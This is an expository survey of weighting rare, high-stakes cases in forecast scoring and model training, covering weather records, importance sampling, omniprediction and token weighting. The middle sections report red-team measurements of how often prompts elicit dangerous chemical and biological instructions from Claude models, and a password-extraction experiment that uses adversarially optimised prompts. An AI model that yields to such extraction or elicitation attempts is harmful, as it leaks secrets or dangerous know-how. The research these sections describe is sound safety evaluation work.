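CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each z, the integrand is the squared error on a yes/no question, such as whether the temperature will stay at or below 40 °C. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies each question's error by a weight w(z). Because this weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, forecasters still minimize their expected error on each question by reporting the probability they believe, so the total remains proper. The earlier mixtures of decision losses over thresholds work in the same way.

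In an example by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the local heat record is 40 °C and the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. If thresholds above the record have a weight of 1 and all others 0, this forecast and two more extreme ones have the following losses.

| Forecast | Loss if it reaches 43 °C | Loss if it reaches 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution around 41 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
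| Certain of 43 °C | 0 | 3 |
| Certain that the record will stand | 3 | 0 |

Under the threshold-weighted score, a forecaster who always predicts 43 °C is penalized on every ordinary day. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score restored the correct ranking, with 0.018 for the perfect forecast, 0.019 for the uninformed one and 0.575 for the extremist.

The gap between 0.018 and 0.019 is small, and a weighted score doesn't necessarily make a better forecast easier to identify. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues tested whether a normal distribution beat a heavier-tailed one when the data were normal. With thresholds far out in the tail, a test using the plain log score correctly favored the normal distribution much more often than tests using weighted scores. If one of the forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares their total log scores over all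 the data, so restricting the comparison to the tail discards evidence.

### Weather records

Researchers who compared AI and physics-based weather models in 2026 reached opposite conclusions, largely because they scored the forecasts differently. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three AI models that each give a single forecast, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The data for 2020 contained 162,751 local heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land.

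The AI models mostly had lower error over all cases, but HRES had lower error on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models extrapolate poorly, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. In announcing the study, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

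Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating forecasts only on observed records creates the forecaster's dilemma, so they added checks that count false alarms. HRES still did better. But errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken are only weak evidence that a model's forecasts are capped, because the perfect forecast in the simulation shows the same pattern.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied several scores to the same forecasts for 2022. The table converts the paper's rates for heat records into numbers per 100 records that occurred, over lead times of one to ten days.

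| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES generally did best when the score counted only the squared error on observed records. When Biegert and colleagues used a threshold-weighted squared error, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. That score penalises false alarms more than misses. If the existing record is 40 °C, a forecast of 41 °C has a loss of 3 when the observed temperature is 39 °C, while a forecast of 39 °C has a loss of 1 when the observed temperature is 41 °C.

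Neither score accounts for how harmful a missed record is compared with a false alarm, which anyone issuing heat warnings has to consider. For every 100 records, HRES catches 26 more than Aurora and raises 88 more false alarms. If each forecast of a record triggers a warning, HRES is the better choice when missing a record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Someone using Aurora could also issue warnings when the forecast is slightly below the record, which would catch more records but raise more false alarms.

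Such adjustments could narrow the gap, because Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Most of the difference in threshold-weighted squared error came from miscalibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them, and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings. It fitted the recalibration to the same data it used for scoring, so the comparison measures the forecasts' potential skill rather than the quality of the forecasts people would have received.

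Comparing systems that forecast probabilities avoids much of this difficulty. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat in 2022. Each produces dozens of possible forecasts, as does the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, the AI systems' squared error on the probability of a heat record was 21% and 24% lower than the ensemble's. Across lead times, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI systems. A standard statistical correction reduced the ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but lowered its squared error by only 14%.

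An AI system can also score better without predicting records any better. For heat records two days ahead, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS was 21% lower than the physics-based ensemble's. About 99% of this improvement came from cases in which no record fell. When a record did fall, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 3% higher than the ensemble's. For cold records broken by at least two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes, however, its threshold-weighted error was about half the ensemble's (0.38 against 0.74 °C). There were only 203 such cases, many of them probably from the same cold spells, and only 28 comparable cases for heat.

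The results also depend on what counts as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard sources, a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5 and the starting conditions of HRES. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the HRES data contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI systems clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against the HRES data, on which developers had fine-tuned them, but not consistently against ERA5. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where their squared errors on the probability of a record were 7% to 19% lower than the ensemble's.

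### Whether the training loss is the cause

The AI models in the study by Zhang and colleagues learned by minimising squared or absolute error, so their forecasts tend towards the middle of the possible outcomes. That middle value is seldom a record, even when a record is quite likely.

Wessel and colleagues found a similar effect within the physics-based system. When records occurred, the single HRES forecast was above the ensemble average in more than 80% of cases and had a much lower error. Both use the same kind of physics, so a failure to extrapolate can't easily explain why the average did worse. But HRES has a finer grid, which may account for part of the difference.

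This makes the loss a likely reason for many of the missed records, but none of these studies trained the same model with different losses and compared the results on records. The probabilistic systems also differ from the older ones in design, training data and starting conditions, and Van Velthoven and colleagues say their comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of probabilistic training. One of their four systems, U-Cast, was first trained on absolute error and then briefly on the CRPS. Comparing its forecasts of records before and after the second stage would test the effect of the loss more directly.

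The experiment that removed strong cyclones from the training data showed that gaps in the data can also cause underestimates. Wessel and colleagues likewise say their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation.

### When testing finds no failures

Engineers who test a machine before release often want to know how often it will fail, and a test without failures tells them less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

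(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Measuring a rate takes even more trials than bounding it. With ordinary sampling, the standard error after n trials is about 1/√(np) times the true rate p. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million trials. All these figures assume the trials are a random sample of real use.

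### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in use. Engineers then correct for the difference with density ratios, as for distribution shift, but they weight tests instead of training data. If situation x has frequency p(x) in use and r(x) in the tests, they estimate the failure rate by adding up p(x)/r(x) for the tests that failed and dividing by the total number of tests. The distribution r is called the proposal distribution.

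Suppose a car fails only when low sun hides a cyclist. Low sun hides a cyclist in 1 of 100,000 trips, and the car fails in 10% of those, so the true failure rate is one in a million trips. If half of the tests use this situation, each of those tests is weighted by the density ratio, 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In 1,000 tests, the car fails about 50 times, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 53 million trips to be equally precise.

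The best possible proposal distribution would sample only failures, each in proportion to its frequency in use. Every test would then have a density ratio equal to the failure rate, so a single test would give the exact failure rate. But engineers would have to know the failure rate and every way of failing to build this distribution.

A poor proposal distribution can produce an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong. Suppose the car also fails 10% of the time when a lorry sheds its load, which happens in 1 of 10,000 trips. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. If the engineers consider lorries unimportant and include this situation in only 1 of 100,000 tests, its density ratio is 10. In 99.9% of runs of 1,000 tests, no such failure occurs, and the estimate is still about one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 11, with an apparent standard error of 14%. In the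 other 0.1%, one failure adds 10/1,000 to the estimate, which makes it about 900 times too high. These rare overestimates offset the common underestimates, so the method is still right on average over many runs.

Drawing half of the tests from ordinary use would keep every density ratio below 2 and prevent the huge overestimate. It wouldn't help much in finding the lorry failures, because 500 ordinary tests would nearly always miss them. For situations they had not thought of, the engineers could rule out only failure rates above about 3/500.

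The method suits the testing of automated vehicles, because real crashes are rare and dangerous to provoke. In 2018, Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues reported that adaptive importance sampling made simulated tests of motorway driving 2 to 20 times as efficient as they were with ordinary sampling. Shuo Feng and colleagues reported a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times in *Nature* in 2023. They used reinforcement learning to teach simulated cars when to make dangerous manoeuvres around the vehicle under test. Because most driving is uneventful, they trained these cars only on data from safety-critical moments. They then tested a real automated vehicle on motorway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic around it.

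Speed-ups from different studies aren't directly comparable, because ordinary sampling needs more trials the rarer the failure is. The estimates also depend on a model of how often human drivers make each manoeuvre. If drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be ten times too low, however many tests the engineers run.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

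Importance sampling must produce failures to count them, which may be unacceptable if a failure during testing does real harm. An alternative is to measure how close the model came to failing and extrapolate from the closest cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies this method to language models, which developers may test on a thousand prompts before users send them billions.

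For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that gets a harmless answer may still have a p of 0.01%, so the measurement is much more informative than a single pass or fail. They convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is nearly a straight line at the top end:

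log(share of prompts above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten points. The score that one in n prompts exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a, and they use it to forecast the worst score among n prompts.

For example, suppose that one in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. On this scale, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A thousand tests would almost certainly show no failure, but by this forecast at least one prompt among 100,000 will probably fail a tenth of the time.

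Small probabilities can also add up to a large risk even when no single prompt is likely to elicit a failure. If a million prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this total risk by drawing probabilities from the test data and the extrapolated tail.

The forecasts were tested on prompts that ask for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the base models behind them. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates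 because they make a model seem safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues warn that a forecast based on only ten scores can change a lot with the choice of test prompts. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text or keyword. This is quicker than sampling many answers, but it only approximates the chance of a useful harmful answer.

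### Training a model to fail predictably

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses when these forecasts go wrong. If the top scores follow a straight line, the forecast is too high on average for almost any practical number of tests. This errs towards caution and fits the finding that only 34% of the forecasts were too low. The forecast is even more cautious if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and less cautious if they become rare more slowly.

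The danger is a rare kind of failure that is missing from the test set. Suppose a kind of prompt that often breaks the model makes up 0.15% of all prompts. A test set of 100 prompts has an 86% chance of containing none, while 2,000 prompts in deployment have a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and extrapolating from them cannot reveal the kind that breaks the model.

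Schwarzer and Niekum propose to fine-tune the model so that such forecasts become accurate. In each training step, they split a pool of tasks at random into a small test set and a large set that stands for real use. They fit the line to the small set and calculate the forecastability loss,

Σ w_j · (forecast_j − actual_j)²

where j runs over the highest scores in the large set that lie beyond the range of the small one. The importance weights w_j make every tenfold increase in the scale of use count equally. Changing the model changes both the forecasts and the actual scores, and gradient descent uses both effects.

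A model could reduce this loss by getting worse, since a forecast that is too high becomes accurate if the actual risk rises to the forecast level. Schwarzer and Niekum saw this happen, so they block every part of the gradient that would raise the risk on a task. They also add a penalty that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

The first experiment gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, and a few contained text that an optimisation program designed to break the model. The tests used passwords that had not appeared in training. The forecastability loss reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt, measured in log probability, by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 8. Training directly against leaks and correcting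 the original model's forecasts afterwards each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 20.

Direct training and the forecastability loss made the model equally safe, each cutting the probability of a leak on the worst prompt by a factor of about 10⁴⁰. At probabilities this low, even a large forecast error hardly matters for a decision. The forecastability loss had a clearer practical benefit on ordinary conversations, where it changed the model's behaviour less than a hundredth as much as direct training did, although both methods used the same kind of penalty against such changes.

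In the second experiment, a program had to cross an 8 × 8 grid to reach a goal. Most grids had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them. The table shows results as multiples of the original program's performance, averaged over 30 runs. The last two columns give the factor by which the forecast's squared error fell, before and after a simple correction fitted to past forecasts.

| Training | Ordinary reward | Worst regret | Forecast error reduced by | After correction |
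|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Direct training against regret | 1.18 | 1/2.6 | 15 | 26 |
| Forecastability loss | 1.27 | 1/3.5 | 14 | 52 |

Here the forecastability loss led to better behaviour than direct training, but its forecasts were more accurate only after the correction.

Both experiments are small, and Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately built the rare failures into them. The training pools contained the same kinds of dangerous prompts and grids as the final tests, and only the passwords and layouts differed. The results therefore show that the loss can help with failures that are too rare to appear reliably in a small test set but that developers already know how to produce. A kind of failure that nobody has found would be missing from the training pool as well as the test set.

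## Models trained before their decisions are known

Developers often train a model before they know who will use it. If mistakes have different consequences for different users, no single set of decision weights is right for all of them. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone has an infectious disease. People may use its prediction to decide whether that person should go for a walk, or whether they should go to work in a nursing home, where a mistake does far more harm. New treatments may later change the consequences of a mistake in ways that nobody could have accounted for in training.

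If a model predicted the true probability of each outcome, each user could apply their own loss function afterwards (ex post weighting). Real models predict these probabilities imperfectly, and their errors may harm some users much more than others.

Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, show the difficulty with a small test problem. In medical terms, it has three groups of patients, and the only input is a test score. The last column gives the straight line with the smallest squared error.

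| Test score | Share of patients | True risk | Risk predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 30% | 85% |
| 0.45 | 60% | 90% | 72% |
| 0.85 | 30% | 40% | 58% |

Suppose doctor A treats patients with a predicted risk above 35%, doctor B treats those above 75%, and each doctor's losses from a false alarm and a miss add up to 1. Using the line, doctor A treats everyone, which adds 5 to the loss per 1,000 patients, compared with the best decisions. Doctor B treats only the patients who score 0.05, which adds 135.

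Each doctor could do better with a cutoff on the test score. Doctor A would add no loss by treating the two groups with higher scores, and doctor B would add 45 by treating the two groups with lower scores. But no single straight line can produce both choices, because patients who score 0.05 would need a predicted risk of at most 35% for doctor A and above 75% for doctor B. The true risks add no loss for either doctor, so one set of predictions can work at least as well for both doctors as their own cutoffs.

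### Omnipredictors

Gopalan and colleagues call a predictor with this property an omnipredictor. For every loss ℓ in a chosen class, it must satisfy

E[ℓ(k_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

Here y is the outcome, p(x) is its predicted probability, H is a class of competing rules (such as cutoffs on a test score), and ε is a small allowance. The function k_ℓ picks the action that would be best if p(x) were the true probability. Developers train p once, and users apply their own k_ℓ without more data.

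This is achievable because the comparison is limited to rules in the class H. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that competing with every possible rule is about as hard as learning the true probabilities. With k input features and only mild assumptions about the data, the error of the learned probabilities can shrink no faster than n^(−1/(k + 2)). With ten features, halving the error could take about 4,000 times as much data.

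Gopalan and colleagues construct omnipredictors through multicalibration, which was first developed to make predictions fair to different groups. They divide the inputs into cells, predict the average outcome in each cell, and refine the cells until, within a typical cell, the output of any rule h in H has almost no correlation with the outcome. The rules can then add little to the predictions. This works for a broad class of convex losses, but they show that it can fail for non-convex losses.

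Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, build on a simpler argument from 2023. In an imagined world where outcomes follow the predicted probabilities exactly, k_ℓ is the best way to choose an action. If the average loss from using k_ℓ differs by at most ε between that world and the real one, and the same is true for each rule in H, then k_ℓ's average loss in the real world is at most 2ε higher than that of any rule in H. Predictions can meet these two conditions without being fully calibrated, which takes much less data than full calibration.

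The table shows roughly how the number of examples grows as ε shrinks. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the complexity of H, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Approach | Growth | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction through full calibration (2023 method) | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Multicalibration, best possible | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |
| Omniprediction directly (Okoroafor and colleagues) | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

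Learning to minimise a single loss also takes about 1/ε² examples, so serving many losses needs hardly any more data than serving one. It can need more computation, because the efficient version of the algorithm uses a subroutine to find the best rule in a class, which can itself be hard.

Okoroafor and colleagues' predictor is also randomised, so two identical patients may get different predictions. Gibbs and Tibshirani removed the randomness for proper scoring rules. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, removed it more generally with about the same amount of data. Their algorithm estimates the outcome directly for inputs that appear often and restricts the random predictions to values near that estimate. It can then fix the remaining random choices in advance with little effect on the guarantee.

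Experiments are still scarce. Gibbs and Tibshirani combined 43 forecasters' predictions of whether Walmart shops would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day. A method that aimed for calibration as a step towards omniprediction had a larger worst-case error than the best single forecaster. Their two more direct methods did better than the calibration-based one.

Developers who only want to adjust an existing model can use a simpler method, isotonic regression, which is standard and minimises squared error. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that it gives an omnipredictor among adjustments that never reverse the order of two predictions. Other work extends the omniprediction guarantee to many tasks as well as many losses (*Panprediction*, 2025) and to outcomes with more than two classes (*Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass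 Omniprediction*, 2026).

### What the guarantee allows

An omnipredictor can still make important errors. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that its average prediction can differ from the average outcome. Suppose half of all patients are certain to be ill, the other half are certain to be healthy, and H contains only rules that treat everyone alike. A model that predicts a 90% risk for the ill and 0% for the healthy does at least as well as any of these rules at every threshold, but its average prediction is 45% when the true average is 50%.

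The allowance ε is also an average over all cases, so an omnipredictor can stay within it and still fail on rare ones. Suppose that in the earlier example, with 10 critical cases in 10,000, the loss is 1 for missing a critical case and 0.001 for missing a routine one. Missing all ten critical cases then adds only 0.001 to the average loss, so an omnipredictor with an ε of 0.01 could miss every one of them. Ruling this out requires an ε below 0.001, which by the same rough count means more than a million examples. Omniprediction therefore still requires enough data on rare cases, even though it allows decision weights to be chosen after training.

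### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, ask for something different. They want users to be able to calculate their expected losses correctly from the predictions alone. A predictor is decision calibrated for a set of losses ℓ and decision rules δ if, for every combination,

E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(p(x)))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(p(x)))]

where ŷ is an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities and y is the real outcome. Suppose there are four equally large groups of patients.

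| Group | Predicted risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% |

Every prediction is wrong, but the errors cancel out for a doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk above 20%. The treated groups, 3 and 4, have predicted and true risks that both average 50%. In the untreated groups, both average 7.5%. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 4, the doctor correctly expects an average loss of 0.40 per patient.

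A second doctor, who has a threshold of 50% and loses 1 for either kind of mistake, treats only group 4. This doctor expects a loss of 0.24 per patient, but the actual loss is 0.34 because the doctor should have treated group 3 instead. The predictions are decision calibrated for the first doctor but not for the second.

If a predictor is decision calibrated for a set of users, none of them can reduce their average loss by adopting the decision rule of another user in the set. However, predicting the overall average for everyone also satisfies the definition, so decision calibration doesn't ensure that predictions are informative. An omnipredictor, by contrast, has to match the best rule in H.

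The advantage of decision calibration is clearest with many classes. Full calibration requires every combination of predicted probabilities to match the observed frequencies. With seven skin conditions and probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 8,008 combinations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of classes. A user with three actions divides these predictions into only three groups. Zhao and colleagues prove that the data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially with the numbers of classes and actions.

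Their algorithm starts with a trained model and searches for a user whose decisions would divide the cases into groups with large average errors. It shifts the predictions in each group to remove those errors, then repeats the search. On photographs of skin conditions, with 500 random losses and three actions, the algorithm brought expected losses closer to actual ones. It reduced the actual losses only slightly and raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. It also helped on everyday images in 1,000 classes, but less.

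Searching for the worst-served user takes the most computation. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) shows that this search is as hard as a learning problem for which researchers don't expect a fast algorithm. The paper proposes a weaker condition that algorithms can check in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy. This condition covers yes/no questions about groups of classes, such as whether an image shows any kind of animal.

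*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends decision calibration to loss functions that are nonlinear in the outcome, such as that of an investor who especially fears losing a lot of money. If describing these functions takes m numbers per outcome, checking decision calibration requires at least about √m examples, which can be far too many. The dependence on m disappears if users respond smoothly, so that they are only slightly more likely to choose a slightly better action. This may describe people fairly well, but it doesn't fit software that switches abruptly at a threshold.

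### What general agents must learn

A model built for one decision can leave out everything that doesn't affect that decision. The results on value equivalence showed that a model can leave out less as the number of tasks it must support grows. Two theorems about what an observer could infer from an agent's choices lead to a similar conclusion.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment where some variables cause others. They change individual variables, tell the agent about each change, and look at its regret. If regret is low under a wide enough range of changes, the agent's decisions reveal an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its reward. The model becomes exact as regret approaches zero.

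For example, a clinic may use body temperature to decide which patients to isolate for flu. If all the patients start taking a drug that lowers fever, a model that has learned only the correlation between temperature and flu will lead the clinic to release infected people. To avoid this, the model needs information equivalent to the facts that flu causes fever and that the drug changes only the fever.

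The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't influence the variables that determine the reward, as when someone bets on the weather. It also assumes that different changes call for different decisions, and it excludes some exceptional environments.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions do change the environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules stay the same. They also assume that for every goal of at most n steps, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that an observer can then estimate the probability of every transition from the agent's choices, and that the estimates improve as n grows and δ shrinks.

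Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. An observer lets an agent choose whether its goal for the next ten attempts is for the door to open at most r times or more than r times. A perfect agent picks "more than r" when r is 6 and "at most r" when r is 7. From these choices, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 65% and 74%, and more attempts would narrow the range. If an agent only has to achieve immediate goals, its choices need not reveal these probabilities.

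The requirement to achieve every goal works like a large importance weight on every transition, however rare, because some goal depends on each one. The requirement is also the theorem's main weakness as a description of real systems, because an agent that does well on average but fails at a few goals doesn't meet it, and a model with limited capacity may be unable to.

Another objection is that the word "contain" is too strong. The proofs show that an observer could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, but they don't show that the agent stores one in a recognisable form or uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. The original result assumed that the agent can see the full state, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only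 part of the state.

### Equal weights on every token

Developers train language models for an especially wide range of uses. The usual pretraining loss weights every token's log loss equally, so perplexity can improve while a model gets worse at what its users need. Suppose a medical note has 100 tokens, one of which is the dose of a drug. A new model lowers the log loss on each of the other 99 tokens by 0.02, but gives the correct dose a probability of 20% instead of 90%. The total loss falls by 1.98 on the other tokens and rises by 1.50 on the dose, so perplexity improves by about 0.5%.

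In 2025, Lizhe Fang and colleagues found that ordinary perplexity was a similarly poor predictor of how well models handled tasks that require a long text. When they calculated perplexity only over tokens that are much easier to predict from the whole document than from a short extract, its correlation with task scores was up to −0.96.

*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) uses the same kind of contrast during training. It compares the predictions of a model that sees a long text with those of one that sees only a short stretch of it, and gives more weight to tokens on which they differ. A character's name might get a large weight if it last appeared many pages earlier. The paper reports that unequal weights improved performance on tasks with long texts.

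Other methods give more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly. According to the same paper, this can favour tokens that are simply ambiguous. In 2024, Zhenghao Lin and colleagues addressed this by training a reference model on high-quality text, then training the main model only on the tokens where its loss most exceeded the reference model's. Their method skips a random digit with a loss of 2.3 in both models, because there is nothing left to learn, but keeps a technical term with a loss of 3 in the main model and 0.5 in the reference model.

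Lin and colleagues continued training existing models on mathematical text. Training on selected tokens raised average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by more than 16 percentage points compared with training on all tokens. With general text, they reported an average gain of 6.8% over 15 tasks. The reference text largely determines which tokens the method keeps, so whoever chooses that text indirectly chooses which uses matter.

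*ESLM* (2025) works without such a reference model. It selects the tokens with the highest loss or the greatest uncertainty, and reports that this saves computation when pretraining small models without making them worse. Selecting by loss can bias the model, however. If the next word is "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, selecting by loss keeps mostly the "no" cases, which pushes the model to overestimate the probability of "no". Selecting by uncertainty avoids this because uncertainty depends only on the preceding text, so both answers stay in their true proportions.

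These weights mostly measure how much a model can learn from a token, not how much harm an error would do. *Beyond Uniform Token Training* (2026) comes closer to a decision weight. It deals with recommendation systems that name a product through a series of tokens, each narrowing the choice. It gives earlier tokens more weight because they do more to determine which product the system recommends. In ordinary text, the harm an error does depends on the reader, so a developer usually can't assign such weights in advance.

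### Adjusting later or weighting from the start

Training broadly and adjusting afterwards is the safer choice when users disagree or their costs may change. Doctor A and doctor B would want different weights, so a model trained with one doctor's weights could serve the other badly. According to the theory of omniprediction, a general model needs hardly any more data than a specialised one. Test results also favour the general approach. Ex post weighting beat weighted training in the tests by Autor and colleagues, and the forecasting model trained on squared error performed best when Lee and colleagues changed the start and destination of the route.

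These arguments assume that the general model still holds the information each user needs, but a small model may have dropped some of it. An omnipredictor can also lack this information if the rules in H can't use it. Developers who know the decision and have limited model capacity therefore have good reason to weight the loss by importance during training, as do those who choose what to keep when they compress a model.

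Developers can also fine-tune a broadly trained model for one use. Importance weights can have a strong effect during such short training, as Byrd and Lipton found with BERT. But a better general model isn't always a better starting point. Jacob Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after instruction tuning, the language model OLMo-1B scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks when pretrained on 3 trillion tokens than when pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Developers who plan to fine-tune a model should therefore judge it by its results after fine-tuning, including on the rare cases that matter to each user.
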